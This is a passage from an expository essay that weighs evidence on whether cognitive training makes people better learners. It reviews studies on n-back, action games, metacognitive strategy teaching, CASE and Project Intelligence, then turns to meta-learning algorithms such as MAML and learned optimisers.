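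Supporters of n-back training doubt that placebo effects explain the gap. They argue that studies with passive controls also tend to differ in other ways, such as country and participants' pay, and that in studies with both kinds of control group, the two groups usually do about equally well. Redick's experiment is consistent with this, because the people who did nothing improved as much as the rest. Gobet and Sala reply that one of the supporters' analyses, by Au and colleagues, counted some studies more than once and mixed near with far transfer. The cause of the gap is not settled, but the better-controlled studies still show small effects or none.

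The most favourable of these figures for n-back training is 0.15 against active controls, or about two IQ points. If the true effect were zero, the odds of getting such a result by chance would be about 1 in 50. Even a gain too small to notice in daily life would be important for theory, since it would show that practice can raise fluid intelligence. However, this average includes the small studies whose control groups' scores fell. Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in far transfer. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that better working memory raises intelligence.

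*Near and far transfer in cognitive training* (2019), the broadest summary, combined 14 meta-analyses with nearly 22,000 participants. It covered memory training, music, chess, video games and games that involve physical exercise. The average effect on far-transfer tests was 0.12 before corrections. It fell to zero when the researchers included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more easily. The differences between types of training were no larger than expected by chance. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, a 2024 review of mental training for athletes, still treats this as the state of the evidence.

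Some researchers respond that the training helps certain people even if the average effect is near zero. Gobet and Sala answer that if the average is zero and some people gain, the training must be harming others, which is implausible. This is a good argument against widespread benefits but a weaker one against rare ones. If one person in twenty gained 0.4 and nobody else changed, the average would be only 0.02, which is too small for these analyses to distinguish from zero.

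### Action games and the speed of learning

Nearly all of this evidence, like Thorndike and Woodworth's, comes from tests that people had not practised. The main claim about action games concerns how fast people improve with practice.

The action games in this research are mostly shooting games such as *Call of Duty*. Players have to respond quickly, watch many things at once, and switch between scanning the whole scene and focusing on one target. Bavelier and Green (2024), in *Learning and Transfer*, argue that playing these games improves attentional control, the ability to focus on what matters for a task and ignore the rest.

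Good attentional control helps little on the first trial of an unfamiliar task, because the person doesn't yet know what to look for. As she works that out, she can take in more useful information on each trial, and her advantage grows. Bavelier and Green therefore expect action games to produce learning to learn rather than an immediately higher score. A short test that reports only an average score could miss this effect, or make fast learning look like existing skill.

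Zhang, Chopin and colleagues, including Bavelier, Green and Jaeggi, tested this in two trials in *Action video game play facilitates "learning to learn"* (2021). Twenty-five people completed the first trial, in Rochester, and 52 completed the second, in Geneva. None regularly played action games. About half played *Call of Duty: Black Ops*, its sequel and *Half-Life 2* for 15 hours each, a total of 45 hours. The others spent the same total time on slower games, such as *The Sims 3* and *Zoo Tycoon*. Both groups played at home over about ten weeks and then learned two new tasks in the laboratory.

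For eight sessions, participants practised judging the tilt of a faint striped patch that appeared for a thirtieth of a second amid visual noise. The patch became fainter as they improved. They also practised dual n-back for seven sessions. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's results to separate the starting level from the rate of improvement. For the striped-patch task, they also estimated each person's final level.

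In Geneva, the two groups started at about the same level on both tasks, but the action players learned faster, by 0.83 standard deviations for the striped patches and 1.15 for dual n-back. Both groups reached about the same final level with the patches. Of the four quantities from the first section, speed of improvement therefore rose, while starting performance and the ceiling changed little. The Rochester trial also found faster learning on both tasks, but its action players started ahead with the patches, which makes it harder to separate learning speed from starting performance.

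The Geneva trial had several safeguards. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who ran the tests didn't know which games each participant had played. Participants didn't know that another group existed. The action players expected a bigger boost to their mental abilities, but those with higher expectations did not learn faster.

A task is only new once, so researchers can't measure how fast someone learns it both before and after training. Zhang and colleagues used a different visual task before training, in which people judged the direction of moving stripes, and planned to analyse the results together with those from the later tasks. But performance before training didn't predict performance afterwards, so they compared the groups only on the later tasks. They acknowledge that they can't confirm that the groups would have learned those tasks equally fast without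 any training. The missing correlation also casts some doubt on their suggestion that people may have a general learning ability, because people who were quick to learn about moving stripes were not especially quick to learn about tilted ones.

The proposed mechanism did not get much support either. Participants who did better on a test of attentional control, which required following several moving faces among many, did not learn faster. The trials had no group that played no games, so they show only that action players learned faster than people who played slower games. They also measured learning on only two tasks, a small sample of what a person might need to learn.

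### The dispute over action games

Bavelier and Green cite meta-analyses that found an average effect size of 0.30 to 0.35 for action-game training on mental skills, mainly in attention and spatial tasks. Gobet and Sala give a figure of 0.08 for far transfer in adults, or −0.01 with active controls and a correction for publication bias. Gobet and Sala point out that studies by Green and Bavelier report much larger effects than studies from other laboratories. They attribute the difference to papers that omitted results or presented overlapping groups of participants as separate samples, and note that Green and Bavelier's laboratory has published a series of corrections.

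Results from elsewhere are mixed or negative. *An investigation of far and near transfer* reports a game study in which people improved on several tests of attention and spatial ability, but an active control group improved just as much. Sala and Gobet describe an experiment with four action games in which players improved only on the abilities their game demanded. *Past Gaming Experience and Cognition as Selective Predictors of Novel Game Learning* cites a study in which habitual action gamers learned a sequence of button presses no faster than people who didn't play, though Bavelier and Green cite others in which gamers learned such tasks faster.

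Most of the tests pooled in the meta-analyses give one score after little practice, so the critical meta-analyses do not refute the claim about learning speed, and the favourable ones are not strong evidence for it. The claim depends mostly on the two trials by Zhang and colleagues. At the end of 2024, Bavelier and Green knew of no other long-term training study that had set out to test it, so an independent replication would be more useful than another meta-analysis.

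Bavelier and Green's best evidence for a practical benefit comes from a trial with 160 Italian schoolchildren. Over six weeks, some played a specially designed action game for 12 hours in total, while the others used Scratch, an educational programming tool. The children who played the action game read faster and more accurately afterwards, and were still ahead six months later. Their school marks in Italian also improved relative to the other group, but only 12 to 18 months after the training. One would expect such a delay if the children had become better at learning. However, the game also included other mental exercises, so the action element may not account for all of the gains. Bavelier and Green also acknowledge that few studies have found that action games benefit reasoning or long-term planning.

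### Better learning of the trained games alone

People can learn faster without scoring higher on tests of general ability. Ward, Paul and colleagues (2017) ran one of the largest brain-training experiments, reported in *Enhanced Learning through Multimodal Training*, in which 318 young adults completed a 16-week programme. Its six games exercised abilities such as planning, spatial reasoning, working memory and task switching, and one was based on dual n-back.

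One group played the games for 48 sessions. A second had 28 sessions of physical exercise and 20 of the games. A third did the same but received a weak electric current through the scalp while playing. The second group wore the electrodes too, but the current was on just long enough to cause the same tingling. An active control group practised visual search and spotting changes in pictures, and there was also a passive control group.

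After 20 sessions of play, both exercise groups had improved more than the games-only group on three of the six games. On two others, including the n-back game, the exercise group that also received the current did better than the other two groups. The sixth game showed no difference. So although all three groups had practised equally often, how much they improved on five of the six games depended on what else they were doing.

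The researchers also gave everyone 12 other tests before and after the programme, covering fluid intelligence, working memory, memory for events and the control of thought and action. No group improved reliably more than the others in any of these four abilities. On one of the 12 tests, the group with exercise and current did better than the passive controls, but not better than the active ones. The games-only group didn't gain in general ability either, though by then it had played more than twice as many sessions as the other two.

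About 200 of the 518 people who enrolled dropped out, and they may have been less motivated or had more to gain than those who stayed. Other kinds of exercise or stimulation might work better. But the trial did produce the intended improvement in learning, so ineffective training can't explain the lack of transfer.

Whether this result shows a gain in intelligence depends on which definition from the first section we use. On the test-score view, nobody became more intelligent, because scores on the varied tests did not rise. On Chollet's view, the exercise groups may have become more efficient learners within the narrow scope of those games. They reached a higher level from the same number of sessions, and neither running nor an electric current would have taught them anything about the games in advance.

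This isn't learning to learn in the usual sense, because the improvement came from exercise and stimulation, not from experience with earlier tasks. The trial also doesn't show whether the same people would have been quicker at an unfamiliar seventh game. None of the 12 tests tracked people learning something new over several days, as Zhang and colleagues did. A trial that did this with a dozen unrelated tasks would be a much better test of whether either kind of training makes people better learners in general.

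## Teaching students to plan, monitor and check their learning

In metacognitive training, a teacher shows pupils how to plan and check their own work, and has them practise until they can do it alone. This is more direct than training with memory games or action games, which exercise an ability that people must then find uses for themselves. If metacognitive training works, pupils should learn more from every later lesson.

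### A lesson in reciprocal teaching

In *Reciprocal Teaching of Comprehension-Fostering and Comprehension-Monitoring Activities*, Palincsar and Brown (1984) worked with American seventh-graders who could read a page aloud well enough but understood little of it. In their method, reciprocal teaching, students ask questions about a text, summarise it, clarify anything confusing, and predict what comes next. Each activity also lets students check their understanding. A student who can't summarise a paragraph has found out that she didn't understand it and should read it again.

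A session lasted about half an hour, with one adult and two students. Suppose the passage is about caterpillars. The adult points to the title and asks what the passage will probably cover. She appoints one student as teacher for the first paragraph, which describes how a caterpillar repeatedly outgrows its skin. Everyone reads it silently. The student teacher then asks a question that might come up in a test. In the study, a girl called Sara asked why the caterpillar's skin splits, which was the paragraph's main point. Next, the student teacher sums up the paragraph in a sentence or so and raises anything unclear. One student, for example, asked how anyone could see heat lightning on a hot summer day. If the text gives a clue about what comes next, the student teacher makes a prediction. Someone else, sometimes the adult, then takes over for the next paragraph.

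At first the adult gives the student a lot of help. Charles, a boy with an IQ of 70 who read four years below his grade, could not form a question about pit vipers on the first day, even after the adult suggested starting with "why", and he had trouble even repeating her question. On the fourth day he supplied most of the words and she put them in order. By the fifteenth day he could ask, without help, why scientists go to the South Pole. The adult gave less help as he improved, following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that children first do with others what they later do alone.

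### What the students gained

Each day the students also read a new passage of 400 to 475 words on their own and answered ten questions about it from memory. This resembles Harlow's method, because each passage was a small new learning task and the score reflected how much a student had learned from it.

Palincsar and Brown compared four groups of six weak readers. One group had about 20 days of reciprocal teaching. Another practised finding answers in the text with a teacher's help. A third only took the daily tests, and the fourth stayed in its normal reading class. Nobody in the reciprocal teaching group scored above 40 per cent at the start. Within 12 days, four of the six were steadily getting 80 per cent and a fifth 70 per cent. Average readers of the same age got 75 per cent. The sixth student went from 10 to 50 per cent. The other groups did not reliably improve, so practice at answering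 questions can't explain the gains.

The gains were still there eight weeks later. In an earlier pilot study, students' scores had fallen from 85 to 60 per cent after six months, but one more day of reciprocal teaching brought them back to 85 per cent.

The improvement also carried over to ordinary lessons. Students took similar tests in their science and social studies classes without knowing that the tests were part of the study, and the reciprocal teaching group rose from about 20 to 60 per cent. They also became better at condensing a text and at spotting sentences that made no sense in a story. But they ranked the lines of a story by importance more or less at random, both before and after the training. All of these were reading tasks, so the transfer was fairly near.

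On a standardised reading test, the six students gained an average of 15 months in comprehension and only one month in vocabulary. The comprehension gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because no comparison group retook the test. The students' schools had also first given the test to groups, whereas the students retook it individually. In addition, students chosen for low scores tend to do better on a second test by chance. Still, these problems should also have affected the vocabulary scores, which hardly changed.

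Six students is a small sample, and Palincsar taught them herself. In a second study, volunteer teachers used the method with their own reading groups and got many of the same results.

### Average effects across hundreds of studies

Charlotte Dignath and Gerhard Büttner pooled 84 studies of this kind of training in *Components of Fostering Self-Regulated Learning among Students* (2008) and found an average effect of 0.69 standard deviations. The effect was larger when researchers taught the students than when regular teachers did. In *Effectiveness of Learning Strategy Instruction on Academic Performance* (2014), Anouk Donker and colleagues found effects of 1.25 in writing, 0.73 in science, 0.66 in mathematics and 0.36 in reading comprehension.

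In *Long-term Effects of Metacognitive Strategy Instruction on Student Academic Performance* (2018), Hester de Boer and colleagues found that the average effect rose from 0.50 just after the training to 0.63 at a later follow-up, whereas the effects of school programmes usually shrink once the lessons stop. The increase would make sense if pupils kept using the study methods they had learned, although researchers who do a follow-up may also run better programmes than those who don't.

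The estimate that teachers in England are most likely to see comes from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools. According to its *Metacognition and self-regulation*, which draws on 355 studies, pupils who are taught to plan, monitor and check their learning make an average of eight months' extra progress over a year. The foundation's companion review, *Metacognition and Self-Regulated Learning* (2025), breaks down the results of 297 studies by what the training taught.

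| Strategies taught | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and comprehension | 90 | 0.68 |
| Problem solving | 72 | 0.73 |
| Critical thinking and argument | 58 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 21 | 0.86 |

These effects are several times larger than the best figure for n-back training, but most of the school studies measured gains in school subjects, often the one in which pupils had practised the strategies. The n-back studies measured gains on intelligence tests that had little in common with the training. The school studies are therefore much stronger evidence that pupils can improve at learning a subject than that they have become more intelligent.

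The averages are probably too high as well. The Education Endowment Foundation lowered its rating of the evidence because people connected with the programmes had evaluated many of them, and such evaluations typically report larger effects.

The choice of test also makes a big difference. In a 1994 review of reciprocal teaching, the median effect was 0.88 on tests written by the experimenters and 0.32 on standardised tests. The experimenters' tests may be too similar to the lessons. But standardised reading tests also depend heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge, which a month of practice at summarising can't improve much. So the larger figure may be right for the skills taught, and the smaller one for reading as a whole.

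The Education Endowment Foundation advises schools to teach these strategies within ordinary subjects. Henshaw's *How to unlock the learning potential of metacognition* reported earlier guidance that schools should abandon separate "learning to learn" sessions. The advice fits Thorndike and Woodworth's finding that training helps where tasks share elements, but there is little evidence for it from direct comparisons. Of the 297 studies in the 2025 review, 256 embedded the training in a topic, which leaves few separate courses to compare them with. The Foundation itself wrote that the review could not establish how important the embedding was.

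### Venezuela's course in thinking

The most ambitious separate course came from Venezuela, which had a government minister for the development of human intelligence, Luis Alberto Machado. He believed that a state could make its citizens more intelligent by teaching them to think. Researchers from Harvard University and the technology company Bolt Beranek and Newman worked with Venezuelan educators on a course for schools, called Project Intelligence. *An overview of Project Intelligence* (De Capdevielle, 1986) describes its aim as improving students' ability to do a wide variety of intellectually demanding tasks. The course covered conventional school subjects only where they served this aim, and it strongly emphasised attitudes that favour intellectual growth.

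The lessons dealt with observing and classifying, using language precisely, reasoning, solving problems, making decisions and inventing things. Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported the trial, which involved about 900 seventh-graders, in *Teaching Thinking Skills* (1986). Twelve classes had about 56 of the lessons during a school year, and twelve similar classes had their usual schooling. Both groups improved over the year, so the effect of the lessons is how much more the first group gained.

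| Test | Extra gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Skills taught in the course | 0.70 |
| Otis-Lennon School Ability Test | 0.43 |
| General Ability Tests | 0.35 |
| Cattell Culture Fair test | 0.11 |

The last three are tests of general ability that the project did not write. The extra gains on them equal about 1.7 to 6.5 IQ points. The middle of this range is well above what memory training has produced against a proper control group.

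It is less clear whether the students became more intelligent. The extra gain was largest on the skills the course had taught and smallest on the Cattell test, which uses abstract figures and few words. The Cattell test has a high loading on g, so a rise in g should have produced a large gain on it. The Otis-Lennon test includes verbal reasoning and classification, which the students had practised for months. They seem to have acquired skills that are useful on many tests, which is more than near transfer in the usual sense but less than a rise in g.

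The control classes had nothing like a special new course, so expectation could account for part of the difference. The trial also had no long-term follow-up, so it can't show whether the students later learned other subjects faster, which would have been the best argument for the programme.

### Cognitive Acceleration and the delayed exam results

Two researchers in London, Philip Adey and Michael Shayer, did look for long-term effects. In the 1980s they developed Cognitive Acceleration through Science Education (CASE). It drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget's view that children reason first about concrete things and only later about abstract possibilities and relations between variables. Adey and Shayer wanted to speed up this change. Pupils aged 11 to 14 took 30 lessons over two years, about one a fortnight. In each lesson they worked in groups on a problem slightly too hard for them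 and then discussed how they had gone about it.

*Let's Think Secondary Science* (Hanley, Böhnke and colleagues, 2016) describes a lesson on classification from a later version of the course. Pupils look at a picture of animals around a pond and say whether it shows more animals that are not ducks or more that are not birds. (Anything that isn't a bird isn't a duck either, so there must be at least as many non-ducks as non-birds.) They sort cards of birds by size and find it hard to say where "small" ends. They choose a more useful feature, sort the birds again, and then get a hummingbird card to see if it fits their system. For homework they design a classification of something unrelated to science.

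Adey and Shayer published their main results in 1993. Right after the two-year course, CASE pupils were ahead of the comparison pupils on Piaget-style reasoning tasks but not in science. Two or three years later, they did better in English and mathematics as well as science in their GCSEs, the national exams that English pupils take at 16. Among boys who had started the course at about 12, the advantage was 0.96 standard deviations in science, 0.50 in mathematics and 0.32 in English. Among girls who had started at about 11, it was around 0.7 in all three subjects.

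This pattern is consistent with a general improvement in learning. The lessons taught no English, and the advantage appeared only after pupils had had time to learn more, so it is hard to explain as teaching to the test.

But the study was small, with 24 classes in nine schools. Hanley and colleagues also point out that the analysis left out two schools that had dropped out or failed to run the course properly. If the CASE classes there had done badly, leaving them out would have made the course look better than it was. The reasoning tasks came from the same theory as the lessons, which gave CASE pupils an advantage on them. The clearest exam gains were among boys who started later and girls who started earlier, and there is no obvious reason for this pattern. In 2000, Shayer reported similar exam gains from a comparison of 11 CASE schools with 16 matched ones, but it is unclear how he selected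 the schools. Schools that take on a demanding two-year programme may also have better science departments to begin with.

### The independent trial

Hanley and colleagues ran a much stricter test in England between 2013 and 2015. Their trial covered 53 schools and more than 8,000 pupils, and they randomly chose which schools would teach Let's Think Secondary Science. Some supporters of CASE had developed this course by revising the original and reducing it from 30 lessons to 19.

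At the end of the two years, the effect on science scores was −0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.04. The trial showed no sign of a benefit, and it was large enough to make even a modest immediate gain in science unlikely. The pupils did slightly worse than the control group in English and mathematics, but chance could explain that. About 26 per cent of pupils did not complete all the tests, so the result is less secure than would be expected from a trial this large.

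Many schools did not deliver the course as planned. In a survey shortly before the end, just over half of the teachers said they had taught at least 13 of the 19 lessons, and a quarter had taught six or fewer, though some of these shared the lessons with a colleague. Teachers were supposed to practise each lesson on an older class first, but a quarter never did. Many had to fit an hour's material into 50 minutes.

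Supporters of CASE can fairly say that this course was shorter and often badly delivered, and that the original pupils were not ahead in science at this point either. The trial did not test general reasoning, so it doesn't show whether pupils made the early gain on which everything else was supposed to depend. Hanley and colleagues recommended looking at the same pupils' GCSE results, which is the comparison that matters most for Adey and Shayer's claim.

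I think the trial should still lower our confidence in the programme. The evidence for a delayed effect comes from studies that the programme's developers ran with small or selected samples. Even if the effect is real, a course that depends on unusually committed teachers may be of little use to most schools.

### Is metacognitive skill part of intelligence?

If planning and checking one's work are part of intelligence, a pupil who learns to do them becomes somewhat more intelligent. The psychologist Robert Sternberg included such processes in his theory of intelligence. Others see them as habits that anyone can learn, whatever their IQ. The Dutch psychologist Marcel Veenman spent years testing both views and a compromise between them, that these metacognitive skills overlap with intelligence but also make a separate contribution.

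In a typical study by Veenman, students take an intelligence test and then think aloud while they solve problems or study a text. Raters judge how well each student plans, keeps track of progress and checks the answer. Veenman then calculates how well the ratings and the test scores predict what the students learn. Veenman, Bernadette Van Hout-Wolters and Peter Afflerbach summarised the results in *Metacognition and Learning* (2006). On average, intelligence alone accounted for 10 per cent of the differences in learning, metacognitive skill alone for 17 per cent, and the overlap between them for another 20 per cent.

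These figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between metacognitive skill and intelligence. Metacognitive skill accounts for 37 per cent of the differences in learning in total, so its correlation with learning is the square root of 0.37, or about 0.61. Intelligence accounts for 30 per cent in total, which gives a correlation of about 0.55. For the two together to account for 47 per cent, they must correlate with each other either at about 0.43 or almost perfectly, and their separate contributions make the second implausible. A correlation of 0.43 is substantial, but it still allows for many clever students who never check their work and many careful ones with modest test scores. Lee Swanson found in 1990 that children with low aptitude scores who knew a lot about their own thinking solved problems better than high scorers who knew little about theirs.

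The compromise view therefore has the best support, though the figure of 17 per cent may be too high. Raters often judge a student's planning on the same task used to measure learning, and a student who understands the material will sound better organised. Short intelligence tests also measure g imperfectly, so some of what looks like a separate contribution could be due to g.

Veenman and Marleen Spaans also compared students aged 12 to 13 with students aged 14 to 15 on mathematics problems and a biology task. How well the younger students planned in one task predicted little about how well they planned in the other, while the older students tended to plan well or badly in both. There were only 16 students in each age group, but the result suggests that metacognitive skills start out tied to particular tasks and become more general with age or experience.

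The definitions from the first section also differ on how to treat a good general method of study. Chollet would count it as part of intelligence, while on the test-score view it matters only if the pupil's scores rise on many different tests.

### Metacognition as a skill that practice makes automatic

None of this explains how people get better at monitoring their own thinking. *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Conway-Smith, 2026), proposes that they learn to do it the same way they learn to drive or do long division. The theory builds on the work of psychologists Paul Fitts and John Anderson, and uses ACT-R, Anderson's computer model of the mind.

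In the first stage, the learner has an explicit instruction, such as "if you can't say what the paragraph was about, read it again". She has to recall it, hold it in mind and carry it out deliberately, which is slow and takes up working memory. In the second stage, practice links the situation directly to the action, so she recalls the instruction less and less often. In the third stage, noticing the situation is enough to trigger the action. ACT-R represents the result as a production rule, which pairs a condition with an action. Charles's progress from copying an adult's questions to asking his own fits this description quite well.

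Students can know good study methods without using them. A student may recite the advice to check her answers and still hand in work full of mistakes, because she has not practised checking enough to do it by habit when she finishes a problem.

The theory predicts that a rule will transfer to any task in which its condition occurs. A skill tied to a specific condition, such as hearing a particular sound, stays with that exercise, while one tied to an abstract condition, such as "my attention has drifted", should help even in tasks that look nothing alike. This gives a mechanism for transfer through Thorndike and Woodworth's shared elements, if those elements are production rules. A pupil who has learned to reread when she can't summarise should therefore do better in history and biology, but not on a geometry problem with hardly any text. She would need a broader rule for that, perhaps to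 stop whenever she can't explain the last step.

Automatic rules should also leave more working memory for the task. So the theory predicts that a strategy may be a burden at first and help only after much practice. This might partly explain the growing effects that de Boer and colleagues found, although Conway-Smith does not discuss that finding.

The evidence comes mostly from attention training. In one experiment, by Mahalakshmi Ramamurthy and Erik Blaser, people practised directing their attention to particular places on a screen and continued to do so when nothing in the task called for it. In other studies, attention improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Skills often follow a curve of this kind, the power law of practice:

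time on trial N = time on trial 1 × N^(−b)

If b is 0.5, for example, a check that takes 16 seconds the first time will take 8 seconds the fourth time and 4 seconds the sixteenth.

Conway-Smith proposes an experiment with about 120 adults, but ran no new experiments with people. Over two weeks, some would practise a metacognitive strategy in seven sessions, and the others would see the same material without practising. The main measures would be how quickly people carry out the strategy and how much effort it takes. The experiment could show that metacognition becomes automatic like other skills. It would not test the prediction about transfer, because it includes no unrelated task on which the trained group should do better.

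Metacognitive learning can also be faster. UCLA's *Metacognitive Learning*, a page on a project led by Falk Lieder, reports early results in which people improved immediately after answering a series of questions about how they made decisions. These results are consistent with Conway-Smith, who allows for other routes, and they suggest that reflection can sometimes replace a lot of practice.

The failure of memory training is a harder problem for the theory. People who practise dual n-back for 20 sessions must often notice that their attention has slipped and bring it back. A rule for doing this is abstract enough that it should carry over to other tests, but mostly it didn't. One could explain this afterwards by saying that people learned rules tied to the task's letters and squares, but Conway-Smith's account would be much more useful to teachers if it could predict, before a course begins,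 how general the rules pupils learn will be.

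## Algorithms that learn a good starting point or a better learning rule

It is hard to tell whether a pupil has a better way of learning or just knows more about the subject. Researchers can separate the two more easily in neural networks, because they can freeze part of a network, erase another part and rerun the test. They can also choose what the outer loop improves, such as the starting weights in model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) or the learning rule in DeepMind's DiscoRL.

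### Choosing where to start

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. A number called the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the gradient is the slope of the loss, meaning how much it rises or falls as each weight changes. Each update moves the weights a short way downhill. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept this procedure and looked for the best place to start it. In its simplest form, their inner loop is one ordinary update on task i:

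θᵢ′ = θ − α × ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the starting weights, Lᵢ for the loss on the task's few examples, ∇ for the gradient and α for the size of the step. The outer loop looks for the starting weights that give the lowest total loss after the update:

minimise over θ: Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

It measures this second loss on fresh examples from the same tasks, adjusts θ slightly to reduce it, and repeats with a new batch of tasks. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model trained by gradient descent.

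Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and two tasks to learn. Task A has the loss θ², so its best weight is 0. Task B has the loss 4(θ − 10)², so its best weight is 10. We set α to 0.1 and ignore the difference between practice examples and fresh ones.

If the weight starts at 5, the slope on task A is 10, and the inner loop moves the weight to 4, where the loss is 16. On task B the slope is −40, and the inner loop moves the weight to 9, where the loss is 4. The total loss after learning is 20.

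The outer loop now computes how this total depends on the starting point. Raising the start by 1 would raise the final weight by 0.8 on task A and by 0.2 on task B. At the final weights, the slope of the loss is 8 for task A and −8 for task B, so the outer gradient is 8 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = 4.8. With an outer step size of 0.5, the start moves from 5 to 2.6, and the total loss after learning falls to about 13.1. Further rounds bring the start to 2, where the total is at its minimum, 12.8.

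Ordinary pretraining would instead minimise the total loss before any update, which puts the weight at 8.

| Starting weight | Total loss before learning | Total loss after one update |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary pretraining) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 12.8 |

MAML's starting point performs much worse before practice and much better after it. One update on task B covers 80 per cent of the distance to the best weight, so the model can start far from it. An update on task A covers only 20 per cent, so it helps to start close.

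Factors like 0.8 and 0.2 take a lot of computation in a large network, so a common shortcut leaves them out. In this example, the shortcut would stop at 5, where 8 and −8 cancel. Finn and colleagues found that on real photographs the shortcut barely reduced accuracy and made the computation about a third faster.

They also tried MAML on sine waves of varying height and position. Given a handful of points on a new wave, the network could predict the rest of it, even if all the points lay in one half of the range. A network trained on all the waves together could not, because different waves have different values at the same input. The MAML network also kept improving with further updates, although the outer loop had optimised only its performance after one update.

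### Few-shot images and what the network reused

MAML became famous for its results on few-shot image tests, in which a program sorts new images into categories after seeing one or five examples of each. One standard test, Omniglot, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. MAML classified new drawings with 98.7 per cent accuracy after seeing one drawing of each of five new characters. MiniImagenet, which contains photographs in 100 categories, was much harder. MAML's accuracy was 48.7 per cent with one photograph of each of five new categories and 63.1 per cent with five. A network with ordinary pretraining scored 28.9 and 49.8 per cent, and guessing would score 20. These were leading results in 2017, but they now matter mostly because researchers dispute what caused them.

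*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested two explanations of how MAML works. The starting weights might let the whole network change quickly to suit a new task, or they might already detect useful features, such as textures and shapes, so that hardly anything has to change.

The last layer of such a network turns features into an answer, and it has to change for each task because its first output might mean "dog" in one task and "aeroplane" in the next. Raghu and colleagues therefore let only that layer change during the inner loop and froze all the earlier ones. Accuracy on MiniImagenet fell only from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent with one example per category, and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent with five. The features barely changed even when the earlier layers were free to adapt.

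They then removed the inner loop completely at test time, discarding the last layer and giving each new photograph the label of the examples whose features it most resembled. This method achieved 48.0 and 62.2 per cent accuracy, about as good as MAML, although no weight changed after training. MAML's apparent fast learning came mostly from features it had already learned during training.

The outer loop was still useful, because the features depended on how the network was trained. Raghu and colleagues compared several kinds of training, giving each network the same test without an inner loop.

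| Training | Accuracy, one example (%) | Accuracy, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Ordinary classification of all training categories | 39.7 | 54.4 |
| None (random weights) | 32.9 | 43.2 |
| All few-shot tasks at once, without an inner loop | 26.5 | 34.2 |

The last kind of training produced worse results than no training at all. The same output has to mean different things in different tasks, so a network that can't adjust its last layer is trained toward contradictory answers, as with the sine waves. Practice at few-shot tasks therefore helped MAML learn good features, even though it hardly needed the inner loop afterwards.

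### Ordinary training and unfamiliar birds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, questioned whether few-shot practice was needed. They trained a network in the usual way to classify the training categories, froze it, and trained a new last layer on the few examples of each new category. Earlier comparisons had tested this method without data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the training images. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, augmentation alone raised the method's accuracy with five examples per category from 54.5 to 62.5 per cent, about level with MAML's 62.7. Much of MAML's original lead therefore seems to have come from comparison with a weak baseline. With one example per category, MAML was still ahead, by 46.5 to 42.1 per cent.

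They also tried a version whose last layer classifies by similarity, which encourages the network to give similar features to all images in a category. This version beat MAML with both one example and five. The result may partly explain why ordinary training did so much worse in Raghu and colleagues' comparison, which tested networks by similarity without having trained them to give images in the same category similar features.

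All these tests took the new categories from the same collection of photographs as the old ones. Chen and colleagues made a harder test by training networks on MiniImagenet and then testing whether the networks could tell bird species apart. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) notes that only 3 of MiniImagenet's 64 usual training categories are birds, and none of the 3 appears in the bird collection. The table shows accuracy with five examples per category. The bird test used a deeper network, so the two columns can't be compared.

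| Method | New MiniImagenet categories (%) | Bird species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, new last layer | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Ordinary training, similarity-based last layer | 66.4 | 62.0 |
| Prototypical networks | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Relation networks | 66.6 | 57.7 |
| Matching networks | 63.5 | 53.1 |
| MAML | 62.7 | 51.3 |

The four methods at the bottom all practised few-shot learning during training, and all did worse on birds than the simplest method. MAML scored 14 points lower. A likely reason is that all their practice tasks came from one collection, so training never rewarded them for adapting to a different one.

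MAML also trained much less on the birds, making its usual few updates while the simple method made 100 to its new layer. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 updates too, its accuracy improved considerably. So the short inner loop was enough for familiar kinds of photographs, where the features were already nearly right, but stopped too early on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, the slot-machine networks trained on linked payout rates relied on the link even when it wasn't there.

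Features that need no adjustment are an advantage only while new tasks resemble the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites a variant of MAML called BOIL, which adjusts the earlier layers in the inner loop and leaves the last one unchanged. BOIL outperformed MAML when the test images came from a different collection. Raghu and colleagues were right about how MAML succeeded on the standard tests, but those tests required little adjustment of the features.

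### Learned optimisers

MAML keeps the update rule and improves the starting weights. When researchers train a learned optimiser, the outer loop instead improves the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the network being trained starts from random weights. Most AI developers use rules that people designed, such as Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. A learned optimiser replaces much of such a rule with a small neural network. In the outer loop, the optimiser trains many other networks, and researchers adjust it to make those networks' losses fall faster.

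These optimisers used to take a lot of computing to train and were unreliable outside the tasks they were trained on. According to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), training VeLO, a learned optimiser from 2022, took 4,000 months of processor time on Google's AI chips, about ten times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks but failed on models with more than 600 million weights.

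Celo2, a learned optimiser, took 4.5 hours to train on a graphics processor. It was trained only on tiny networks that classified images of 8 by 8 pixels, in runs of at most 2,000 steps. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than those networks, and did better than AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. It also worked for 50,000 steps on an image model and matched AdamW at training agents to play Atari games.

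People still designed much of the method. The user must choose the step size, and the software rescales every update so that the learned network mainly determines its direction. Celo2 also borrows a mathematical operation from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimiser, and uses AdamW to update some weights. A simpler version without the last two additions still trained a language model stably, but less well.

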